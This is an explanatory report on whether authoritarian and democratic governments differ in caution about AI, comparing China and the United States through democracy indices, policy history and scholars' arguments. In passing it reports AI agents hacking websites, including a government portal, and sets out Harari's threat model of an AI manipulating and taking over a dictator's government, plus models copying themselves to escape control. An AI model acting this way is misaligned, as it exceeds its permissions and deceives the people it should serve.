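# Do authoritarian and democratic governments differ in their caution about AI, and how does this affect the AI race?

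## What counts as caution about AI, and which governments are compared?

Governments that build or regulate artificial intelligence differ in how much danger they will accept for the sake of progress. Whether the form of government explains this difference is disputed. Some writers expect authoritarian leaders, especially China's, to be more careful because such leaders fear anything they cannot control. Others expect them to be less careful because closed states hide danger and punish people who warn of it. A third group thinks that rivalry and the desire for growth push every state to build fast, whatever its form of government. The answer matters for the competition between the United States and China because each government's pace depends partly on how careful it believes the other to be.

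Xi Jinping, who heads a one-party state, and Donald Trump, an elected president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the Chinese state news agency's wording, which Rediff carried in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Earlier that day Trump had told the assembled leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. This contrast is weak evidence of a difference between authoritarian and democratic governments, because such remarks are easy to make and the two men differ in far more than the kind of state they lead. Trump also told the summit that "we have to be careful", and the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both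 wanted reasonable rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*.

### Telling the two kinds of government apart

An authoritarian government faces few independent checks, and voters cannot remove its leaders through free elections. Voters choose a democratic government in free elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press limit its power. Regime type means how authoritarian or democratic a government is.

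Two organisations publish the measures that researchers use most readily. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with its institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts, typically five or more for each item, to score hundreds of features of a political system. From these it builds a Liberal Democracy Index running from 0 to 1, which combines the quality of elections with the strength of the checks on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, also sort states into four categories:

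- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom for them to be fair.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair ones.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, along with equality before the law.

Freedom House, a non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. Its scores for most of the states below come from *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The Emirati score comes from its country page, *United Arab Emirates*, and the Saudi score from an older edition, *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025).

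| State | V-Dem category, end of 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Liberal democracy | 0.85 | 99 |
| Finland | Liberal democracy | 0.81 | 100 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 81 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 18 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 12 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 9 |
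| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 9 |

The European Union is more varied than its two Nordic members in the table. Its members' scores on the V-Dem index range from 0.88 for Denmark to 0.32 for Hungary, with France at 0.80 and Germany at 0.78. Hungary is the only member state that Nord and colleagues class as an autocracy. Russia ranks above the Emirates by category, because it holds multiparty elections, but below them by score. V-Dem and Freedom House both rely on expert judgement (Freedom House uses the views of local experts, as Pew Research Center notes), so their agreement about a country is somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

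Much of the comparison depends on how the United States is classified. For over fifty years V-Dem's data put it among the liberal democracies. Nord and colleagues now class it as an electoral democracy, after its score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year. The V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, and Nord and colleagues note that measurement error may have placed the country one category too low. The losses came mainly in oversight of the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Scores for the conduct of elections did not change, but V-Dem rates those only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 election. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary. Freedom House recorded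 a milder decline of 3 points, which left the country in its "Free" group but with its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

On both measures, the United States is still a democracy and still very far from China, but its checks on government have weakened. This should make Washington less cautious in 2026 than in 2024 if caution comes from courts, legislators and reporters, but not if it comes from elections.

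### What a cautious government is cautious about

In an AI race, caution means being willing to give up speed or capability to lower risk. This definition excludes some policies that look like restraint. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Trump administration announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad. Those limits aim to slow China down, so they don't count as caution about America's own models, even if American chip firms lose some sales.

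It also matters which risk a government wants to lower, since it can be strict about catastrophic risk and lax about political risk, or the reverse. Catastrophic risk is the chance that accidents, misuse (such as a terrorist getting help with a bioweapon) or loss of control will cause harm on a national or global scale. Political risk is the danger that AI poses to a government's hold on power, for example by spreading forbidden speech.

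*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes an example of each from early Chinese policy. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry published six ethical norms for AI, one of which asked that AI always stay under human control. That norm addresses loss of control, but it was soft law, or nonbinding guidance. Over the following year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Communist Party's main internet regulator, issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies had to carry out "safety/security evaluations" of their algorithms to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A count of AI rules is a poor measure of caution because it doesn't distinguish binding rules on political and other risks from nonbinding guidance on catastrophic risk. Both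 examples predate ChatGPT, and they don't establish where Chinese policy stands now.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about a model that escapes its operators, a hacked server or a chatbot that discusses a banned subject, and readers can tell which only from context. Sheehan thinks that when senior party leaders spoke for years of safe, reliable and controllable AI, they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. Safety and security risks can also coincide, since an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten a ruling party along with everyone else.

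Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Small and partial versions have already happened. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. Daily Sabah noted in its report from the summit that agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Other developers then reported similar incidents. The extreme version remains hypothetical. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory and once led a study session on AI for the party's Politburo, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on a system that improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses human abilities. He and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless people developed sufficient countermeasures. Scientists in China and elsewhere disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen, and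 a government that doubts the danger may refuse to slow down without being reckless given what it believes.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can be on the frontier one year and well behind it the next without changing. Most of the catastrophic risks under discussion concern frontier models or their successors. A state whose companies build none can therefore show caution about them mainly in how it buys or regulates other countries' products.

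In an AI race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. That fear distinguishes a race from ordinary commercial competition, and it is easy to find in both Washington and Beijing. Trump has argued that the United States must keep its lead over China. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party phrase meaning roughly that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

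### Four grades of evidence

If caution about AI means giving something up, the best evidence of it is a sacrifice that a government has actually made. Most of the available evidence is weaker. It helps to sort the evidence into four grades, each harder to fake than the one before: what leaders say, what binding rules require, what officials enforce, and what capability or speed a government gives up.

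Official statements are the weakest evidence of caution, because they commit nobody, may be aimed at audiences abroad, and are easy to reverse. The same is true of non-binding declarations. In late 2023 China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about frontier AI from a British summit. Sheehan points out that the text placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had a reason to sign whether or not they shared its concerns, because they feared exclusion from international rule-making. Statements still provide some evidence, and their context can help. When China's party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety, it put the call in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-made content elsewhere. Sheehan reasonably infers that the leaders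 had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship.

A binding rule takes more effort to produce. Ministries have to agree on a text, companies object when they learn what it will cost them, and the finished rule gives officials and courts requirements they can enforce against developers. A government that only wanted to look careful would be taking on a lot of trouble, but it could avoid this by setting the thresholds so high that no company needs to change anything, or by passing the rule and not enforcing it.

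Enforcement is therefore better evidence of caution. To enforce a rule on dangerous models, a state must hire people who can test them and be willing to fine or block a company it may be proud of. This is hard to fake because the company knows whether it happened, and its competitors probably do too. However, a long record of penalties for forbidden speech is good evidence that a state can enforce its rules, but not that it is concerned about catastrophe. Outsiders can also follow enforcement more easily where courts publish their rulings and reporters are free to ask questions, so a thin record from a closed state may reflect secrecy as much as inaction.

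Giving up capability or speed is the hardest sign of caution to fake, because a government that holds back a powerful model, or forgoes computing power it could have had, accepts that its rival may pull ahead. This is a costly signal, meaning an act that an incautious government would be unwilling to take. But a slowdown can have causes other than government caution. A state that cannot get enough advanced chips may present a slow programme as prudence. A company may also delay a model on its own initiative, which shows more about the company than about the government.

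The ranking only applies when comparing evidence about the same risk. Strictly enforcing a rule that AI-made pictures must be labelled, for example, is little evidence of caution about catastrophic risk. Some useful acts also fall between grades of the ranking. Sheehan suggested watching whether China would set up a public institute to test frontier models, as Britain and the United States had done. Unlike a speech, such an institute requires money, staff and agreement between ministries that have been at odds, but it slows developers only if someone acts on its findings.

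### Two cases and too many explanations

Even if China were more careful than the United States on all four grades, that would not show that authoritarian rule was the reason. China is authoritarian, but it is also behind in the race, short of the best chips, and led by Xi Jinping. The United States is democratic, ahead, well supplied with chips, and currently led by Donald Trump. These two countries host most of the world's frontier developers, and with only two cases, any of the four differences could explain the contrast. More detail about the same contrast would not show which one does. For example, a country that is behind might well ask for shared limits because they would hold back the country ahead, which might refuse them for the same reason. If so, each country would have argued the other's position in Shenzhen if their places in the race had been reversed.

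Comparing each country with its own past avoids part of the problem. In November 2024 Joe Biden agreed with Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). By September 2026 his successor, Donald Trump, had dismissed warnings of catastrophic AI risk as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The president had changed under the same constitution, which favours the leader in office as an explanation. But V-Dem's score for the United States dropped by 0.18 in the first year of the new presidency, so the episode also fits the view that weak checks lead to carelessness. The shift may be smaller than it seems, because the American treasury secretary said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi agreed on keeping humans involved in major military decisions, which is close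 to what Biden had agreed.

In China, by contrast, policy changed while the regime and leader stayed the same. Sheehan traces concern about extreme risks from a few senior scientists around 2020 to the party's call for oversight in 2024. Regime type alone does not explain that shift; the arrival of ChatGPT and warnings from respected Chinese computer scientists are more likely causes. The political system may still have affected whose views officials considered. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies in China, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate.

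Other countries add variation that a comparison of only two cases lacks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who like Trump leads a democracy, told the same gathering in Shenzhen that the absence of global AI governance was an "enormous risk". The EU states, the Gulf monarchies and Russia have very different types of regime but all trail the two leading countries, so comparing them holds position in the race roughly constant. However, few of them have a frontier developer to restrain, so the evidence about them is mostly limited to rules and enforcement.

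## Could the type of government make a state more or less cautious?

Writers have proposed several reasons why the form of government might affect caution about AI, and the reasons point in opposite directions. Authoritarian rulers might be more cautious because of what they fear and how quickly they can act. But they might also be less cautious, mainly because people are afraid to bring them bad news.

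### A party that tolerates no rival

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), asked Victor Shih how China's leaders think about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Shih directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego and studies the Chinese elite. His answer amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

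1. The Chinese Communist Party puts its own power ahead of other goals, including economic growth and public health.
2. Its leaders fear that somebody, abroad or inside the party, will use advanced AI to take that power away.
3. They will therefore want a reliable way of stopping AI before they push it as far as it can go.

On the first premise, Shih said that the party would reject a policy that loosened its control of the banks or made scientists more independent, even if the party could survive the change. He said it would accept some deaths, or a few years of slower growth, to keep that control. To support the conclusion, he cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the party's seven-member top committee and oversees technology and cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih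 contrasted this with the United States, where he thinks all but one or two companies are trying to reach AGI as soon as possible.

The evidence that these brakes exist is thin. Ding's speech committed China to nothing, and he gave it to a foreign audience. Shih also expects the party to place people with the power to halt AI in every agency and company that uses it. He said he was "all but certain" that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled the industry in early 2025, already had such a person. But he inferred this from China's large internet companies, which he says all have a team like this.

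Even if the safeguards exist, they may be meant for political risks rather than for dangerous AI behavior or misuse. When Patel asked what would make somebody shut an AI down, Shih's first example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could contain it. An employee watching for forbidden speech may not notice that a model has copied itself to another server or helped a customer design a pathogen.

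The two kinds of risk do overlap, and Shih mentions the fear that an AGI might "take off" and undermine the party's authority. But most of what he describes is fear of a human enemy using powerful AI. A party with that fear might hold back AI development, or it might make sure that it owns the best AI. And if, as the first premise says, leaders would accept deaths to keep control, they have little reason of their own to prevent an accident that kills people but leaves the party in charge.

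Patel objected that China's leaders had responded to DeepSeek with enthusiasm. Xi met its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the big technology companies adopted its model as fast as they could, with official encouragement. Shih agreed, and said that the party would pour in money and help the company find chips. He thinks the leaders want to develop AI quickly while keeping the ability to slow it down. He may well be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because a country that is developing AI quickly and could slow down looks just like one that couldn't, until it needs to.

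Shih expects only one immediate drawback, which is censorship. He thinks AI-made content will run into a "big roadblock" in China because officials will insist on human checks, even for a model trained to avoid banned subjects. Patel pointed out that China had built TikTok and other leading content companies under the same censors. Either way, human checks slow the use of AI for videos or travel bookings, but not the training of a more capable model, which carries most of the catastrophic risk.

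### Stopping a company without a court

A second reason to expect caution from an authoritarian government is that it can restrain companies more easily, whatever its motive. American companies may generally do whatever no rule forbids, while a Chinese company knows that officials may close it or jail its managers without first passing a law against what it did. If each government learned that a company in its country was training a dangerous model, Washington would need a legal power that fitted the case, and the company could sue, lobby legislators and appeal to the public. The leadership in Beijing would only need to decide to stop the company. Chinese companies also have less political influence to prevent such a decision, which fits Sheehan's account of who advises each government.

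This gives an authoritarian government the ability to be careful, but not necessarily the desire. The power to stop a company overnight also lets the government remove every obstacle in a company's way just as quickly, including safety rules. Patel asked what would happen if DeepSeek needed every AI chip that Huawei could make, along with land and electricity for data centres. Shih replied that Xi could give one official the authority to arrange it by fiat.

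In such a system, much depends on what Xi believes. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top committee, used to debate as formal equals and sometimes overruled the party leader, according to Shih. Most decisions now go to smaller groups that Xi heads, where almost everyone else ranks below him and nobody would dare to disagree. Staff prepare a briefing book of options, and he chooses. A warning about AI can reach him through scholars who lecture to the Politburo and take unscripted questions afterwards, and what Xi says at the end becomes policy. If a scientist convinced him that a model was dangerous, work on it might stop within days, but if he remained unconvinced, no court, opposition party or newspaper could make him stop it. The power to halt firms therefore widens the range of what China might do, without clearly making caution more likely.

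The claim about lobbying also needs a qualification. Shih describes local governments that borrow money to invest in technology start-ups and to build science parks for them. When a city owns part of an AI company, its officials have a reason to want the company to grow even if no one lobbies them.

But arbitrary power can also keep officials from learning about dangers. A company that they can close without warning has a strong reason not to tell them when a model misbehaves, and they can't impose an overnight ban in response to a problem nobody has reported. The company will also learn to avoid whatever the leadership is known to dislike, which helps suppress forbidden speech but does much less to prevent dangers the leadership hasn't yet thought about.

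### An AI and a paranoid ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a different reason why a dictator should be afraid. In Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of how information holds societies together, the danger comes from the AI that a ruler relies on, with no human enemy behind it. Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, explained the underlying idea to the magazine Noema. A dictatorship is a centralised information network, in which news flows to one place and orders flow out of it. A democracy spreads both over many places and has ways of correcting mistakes made at the centre, such as elections, courts and free media. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

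1. Where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state.
2. Autocrats tend to be extremely paranoid, and paranoid people are easy to manipulate.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI will be better at manipulating them than any human courtier.
4. In a democracy, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president would still face other centres of power.
5. An AI can therefore take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy.

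For the fourth premise, Harari told SpotMedia in *AI is not all good news for dictators* that the obstacles in the United States include Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and non-profit groups.

His evidence comes from the history of courts and palaces. No democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Harari's longest example is Tiberius, who lived on the island of Capri while his subordinate Sejanus controlled his bodyguards and all his communications with the outside world. Sejanus became the real centre of power. Tiberius escaped by secretly winning over Macro, who commanded Rome's fire brigade and night watch. Macro overthrew Sejanus, received command of the imperial guard as his reward, and a few years later had Tiberius killed.

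Tiberius could only get rid of one overly powerful subordinate by creating another, and Harari thinks that AI puts dictators in the same bind. A dictator who distrusts his human subordinates can rely on AI and may become its puppet, or he can set up a human institution to supervise it, which may limit his own power. He also has fewer ways to control a machine than to control a general. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Harari's *Nexus*, regimes that rule through fear and punishment struggle with bots, which are immune to both.

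Harari draws two conclusions from this. The first is that dictators have more to fear from AI than elected leaders do. He told Noema that a dictator "should be terrified by AI", and he advised the likes of Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro not to rush to embrace it. If he is right, authoritarian states ought to be the more careful ones. The second is that dictators endanger everyone else. In *Nexus* he says they are probably the "weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", because an AI could seize power more easily by ingratiating itself with a ruler than by escaping from a laboratory.

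Both conclusions follow from the same premises, and which one holds depends on whether the ruler sees the danger. A ruler who sees it will keep AI away from important decisions, while one who doesn't will hand it more and more of them, and nobody beneath him will be in a position to object. Harari has said that all such a takeover still needs is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up. Authoritarian rule therefore makes the ruler's judgement about AI matter more without improving it.

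Some rulers may judge badly. Harari notes that central planners in the Soviet Union failed partly because no group of officials could process all the information that reached Moscow. AI seems to offer a solution, which will tempt a ruler who wants to run everything himself. If he gets his information through the AI, he may also have trouble learning that it is misleading him. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) likewise argues that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. Harari adds that the danger would arise even if only a few dictators trusted AI. This risk therefore depends more on the least careful ruler than on the average one.

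The argument is a limited guide to the AI race because it concerns how rulers use AI in governing, whereas the race is mostly about building more capable models. Xi could refuse to let an AI choose his policies and still press Chinese companies to catch up with American ones. The argument also depends entirely on an analogy, since no AI has yet captured a government. Sejanus commanded soldiers as well as controlling the emperor's letters. An AI adviser would have no soldiers unless the ruler also gave it command of armed forces. But Harari would answer that control of the information is enough.

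The first premise fits some authoritarian governments better than others. A party whose leaders really argued with one another would be harder to capture than a personal dictatorship. According to Shih, China has moved towards personal rule under Xi, which brings it closer to the case Harari describes.

Harari gives a good reason to doubt the fourth premise, about democracies. Checks on power only work if the people who operate them understand what they are checking. He describes a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use secret algorithms' estimates of how risky a defendant is, as long as each estimate came with a written warning about possible bias. The court gave no concrete instructions on how to be careful, and Harari calls the warning an empty gesture. A court did review the technology, as one would hope in a democracy, but the review changed very little. A democratic government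 also faces fewer obstacles where the checks themselves have weakened, as V-Dem's experts think they have in the United States.

### Bad news that never reaches the top

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, makes the fullest case that authoritarian rule produces carelessness. Drexel and Kelley, who were then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China, and they describe two ways in which suppressing information causes disasters.

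In an authoritarian state, an official who reports a problem to his superiors risks his position, so he keeps quiet, and a problem that would have been easy to fix grows into a crisis. The state also censors news of accidents to protect itself from criticism, and people can't demand reforms after a disaster that they never heard about or aren't allowed to discuss. Businesses therefore face few consequences for their mistakes and go on making them. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". They link it to the Chinese public's unusual optimism about AI and contrast it with the United States, where legislators in Ohio were working on new railway safety rules within months of a toxic derailment in the town of East Palestine.

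Most of their evidence comes from public health. In the 1990s at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports. Many of those officials were promoted even after the suppression and its effects became known. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, but the authorities did not acknowledge that it spread between people until 20 January. By then seven million people had travelled out of the city.

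The strongest evidence here comes from SARS and COVID together. After SARS, the Chinese government knew what had gone wrong, had every reason to fix it and spent heavily on doing so, yet officials still held back warnings about COVID. This suggests that money and good intentions at the top may not be enough while reporting bad news remains dangerous for lower-level officials. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because Drexel and Kelley collect Chinese failures without looking as hard for democratic cover-ups or for accidents that authoritarian governments handled well. They also mention the Chernobyl explosion, but a list of disasters cannot show how often each kind of government avoids one.

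Hidden bad news makes a state less safe even if its leader is very willing to give up speed for safety, because he may never learn that he needs to. In practice, it also makes leaders less cautious, since someone who rarely hears of accidents will think AI is safer than it is and give up less to guard against its risks.

How Xi promotes people may add to the problem. Shih says that some officials rise despite poor records, perhaps because Xi finds it easier to trust weak officials, who depend on him. Shih's example is He Lifeng, a vice premier whom he blames for an enormous property bubble in Tianjin. Shih thinks better of Ding Xuexiang, whom he puts in the top quarter of the Politburo as a choice to run AI policy. But an official who owes his whole career to Xi is poorly placed to tell him that a project he favours has gone wrong.

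Drexel and Kelley's case of the biologist He Jiankui also bears on the power to halt. He secretly edited the genes of human embryos, which led to the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In their account, he at first received praise in China, and the government turned against him only after an international outcry, then sent him to prison. The state easily stopped him once it chose to, but the children had already been born.

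Drexel and Kelley anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that much of Chinese AI law serves to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China trails the United States, so its models should be less dangerous. They reply that developers can steal or copy an advanced model, strip out its safety features and combine it with other systems. They also concede that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it is building new capabilities first. The discovery in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are safer. A lack of reported accidents in China could mean either that few happen or that the country hides them.

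One of their arguments is that ambitious challengers accept more risk than established powers do, because challengers are trying to overturn an advantage. That would apply equally to a democracy that had fallen behind, so it isn't evidence that the type of government affects caution.

### Whether open societies correct mistakes in time

Condoleezza Rice, a former American secretary of state who now directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in Big Technology Podcast's *Condoleezza Rice* (2025) that democracies are safer stewards of frontier technologies. According to Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that the AI race between the United States and China will define the world order*, she has also praised institutional checks and balances and predicted that China would hide its AI problems and lie about them, as she says it did with COVID.

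This argument depends on the claim that open societies are better at correcting mistakes. Anyone who builds a new technology will make mistakes. In an open society, reporters, courts and legislators expose them, and the embarrassment forces somebody to fix them. A democracy should therefore end up with safer technology even if it was no more careful at the start. It might even start out less careful, because people who are confident they can fix a mistake have less reason to avoid making it.

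This kind of correction helps only if the society survives the mistake and can still learn from it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a closed state will have 21 serious AI accidents, while an open state learns from the first and has only 11. If each accident has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the closed state has about a 19% chance of suffering an irreversible accident and the open state about 10%, so openness nearly halves the risk. If each accident has a 50% chance of being irreversible, the risk is above 99.9% for both, and openness makes almost no difference.

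The argument is strong if small AI accidents usually come before large ones. People who expect a long series of partial failures, like the hacking incidents of 2026, have reason to value a free press highly, because each failure is a chance to learn. The argument is weak if the first serious failure may be final, so people who expect advanced AI to escape human control suddenly will give it little weight.

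The other objection is that private companies hold much of the relevant information, in democracies as elsewhere. A newspaper can legally publish what it learns about a laboratory, but it has no right to inspect it. Companies keep their methods secret from competitors, and this secrecy also hides safety problems from everyone else. A developer in California may therefore reveal no more than one in Hangzhou.

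Even so, the two countries differ in how they treat employees who speak out. An American engineer worried about a model can go to a reporter or a legislator, but may lose their job for it. Drexel and Kelley recount that the Chinese authorities harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to publicise the danger of COVID. A Chinese engineer would do better to warn the party privately, which works only if the official who receives the warning wants to hear it.

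Exposing a danger also has to lead to action. If a free press reveals a danger and the government dismisses it, as Trump has done with warnings of catastrophic AI risk, the public is no safer until voters, courts or legislators force a change.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are only worth having if the evidence could count against them. Each leads to different expectations about what governments will do.

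| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling parties fear anything they can't command | China delays or restricts its own most capable models, including ones that produce no forbidden speech | Strict censorship alongside no limits on dangerous capabilities |
| Authoritarian leaders can halt firms at once | Orders to stop follow quickly after leaders learn of a danger, and orders to speed up come just as abruptly | Long bargaining with companies before any halt |
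| An AI need only manipulate one ruler | Dictators who see the danger keep AI out of top-level decisions, and those who trust it rely on it more than elected leaders do | Similar reliance on AI at the top of both kinds of government, whatever the rulers believe |
| Officials hide bad news | Chinese AI accidents come to light late, through leaks or foreigners, and similar ones recur | Prompt official reports of accidents, followed by changes |
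| Open societies correct mistakes | Accidents in democracies become public and lead to binding changes | Accidents become public and nothing changes |

Several of these could be true together. China's leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI and have the power to stop any company, yet still learn of a danger too late because nobody told them. Their speeches and laws would then look more cautious than the country's laboratories were.

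Counting reported accidents won't show whether the type of government affects a state's caution, because accidents can go unreported. Flaws that outsiders can find are better evidence. DeepSeek has released a model that anyone can download, so foreign researchers can test it for dangerous behaviour without relying on reports from Chinese officials.

The effect of a state's position in the race is harder to separate from the effect of its type of government. If challengers take more risks simply because they are behind, China should become more careful if it overtakes the United States, and the United States should become less careful. If China takes more risks because its officials hide bad news, overtaking should not change that, since officials would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

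## Do rivalry and growth push every government to deploy fast?

Another view is that the pressure to deploy AI fast is so strong, in Washington and Beijing alike, that the form of government makes little difference. On this view, leaders, elected or not, want armed forces that can match a rival's, a growing economy, money to spend and successful companies at home, and slowing AI down puts all of these at risk.

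### What leaders gain from speed

Authoritarian and democratic governments probably differ least in their desire for military advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes American and Chinese officials who describe the other side as a threat. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces. China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in 2023 that military AI might change how wars are fought, and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony". A democracy with a stronger, hostile rival would feel much the same pressure as an authoritarian government, though a ruling party might have more to lose than an elected president, since defeat in war could end its rule altogether.

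Both kinds of leader need economic growth, but for different reasons. China's Communist Party isn't elected, so it bases much of its claim to rule on rising living standards. Elected leaders need growth before the next vote, and may give less weight to an accident that would happen under a successor. It's unclear which pressure is stronger. If Shih is right that the party puts control first, control outweighs growth in China when the two conflict, but training a more capable model rarely causes such a conflict. In a democracy, growth from AI may also make leaders more cautious, because voters who lose their jobs to AI can vote against the leaders who welcomed it.

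Governments differ more clearly in what they buy. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argued in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate that authoritarian states create demand for AI because they use it to watch their own people. She cites research by David Yang and co-authors, who found that Chinese AI firms with government contracts tend to be more innovative and commercially successful. The contracts give them data to train on. China and the United Arab Emirates have privacy laws, but Zhang says they often enforce them loosely because they want to promote AI. The European Union also wants growth, but it has banned facial recognition in public spaces with a few narrow exceptions. The desire for growth therefore doesn't push every government equally hard, at least for this technology. Facial recognition is a poor guide to how governments treat frontier models, however, since a state can spy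 on its citizens without building one.

A government's desire for revenue can conflict with its desire to stay ahead in AI. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the federal government would collect a 25% duty on each chip. Officials also hoped that the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

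Authoritarian states often earn money from AI through ownership as well as taxes. Zhang describes the Chinese government as a supplier, customer and investor in the industry. In the Emirates, the sovereign wealth fund backs the leading AI company, G42, which the government's national security adviser chairs. An owner loses more from a delay than a government that only taxes the profits, so these states probably have a stronger financial incentive to deploy quickly. That incentive comes from state ownership, so a democracy that bought large stakes in its AI companies would have it too.

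Pressure from national champions, the companies a government treats as representing the country, is easiest to see in the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. That November Nvidia head Jensen Huang predicted that China would win the AI race and complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations". The White House had just refused to let Nvidia sell a new chip to China, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

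Chinese companies have less freedom to campaign like this, but a company whose chairman is a senior official has little need to lobby. Champions may therefore press as hard on authoritarian governments as on democratic ones. They would do so through ownership instead of public argument, so outsiders would see much less of it.

### How each side uses the other

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments have turned these incentives into a case against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and deal with safety afterwards. Because each rival reasons this way, both end up with fewer safeguards and neither gains a lasting lead.

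He cites direct evidence from America. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, saying it threatened American leadership. Democrats also say America must stay ahead, but argue that good rules would help. American officials have rejected a global pause because, they say, authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

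The Chinese evidence is less direct. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to master advanced chips and basic software, but also warned of "unprecedented risks". In 2023 the government published draft rules for generative AI that would have required every provider to get a licence in advance and guarantee that its output was true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the censorship rules and security assessments. Abiri sees this as a narrower form of the same sacrifice, one that speeds up development without loosening political control.

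This doesn't show that Beijing cut rules because of the United States. Abiri quotes Americans who cite China as a reason for fewer rules, but no Chinese official who cites the United States. He concedes in a footnote that the evidence on China is more circumstantial, because outsiders must infer intentions from speeches and revised rules. Officials could have dropped the requirement that AI output be true because no company could meet it.

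He also describes China's 2023 measures in two ways that fit together badly. He says Beijing was removing restraints when he argues that both countries are deregulating, but he calls the same measures strict when he argues that rules don't ruin an industry, noting that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. Both descriptions can be true, because the final rules were looser than the draft but still stricter than having none. But China added binding rules, even if they were weaker than first planned, so it did not deregulate in the way that Trump did when he cancelled Biden's order.

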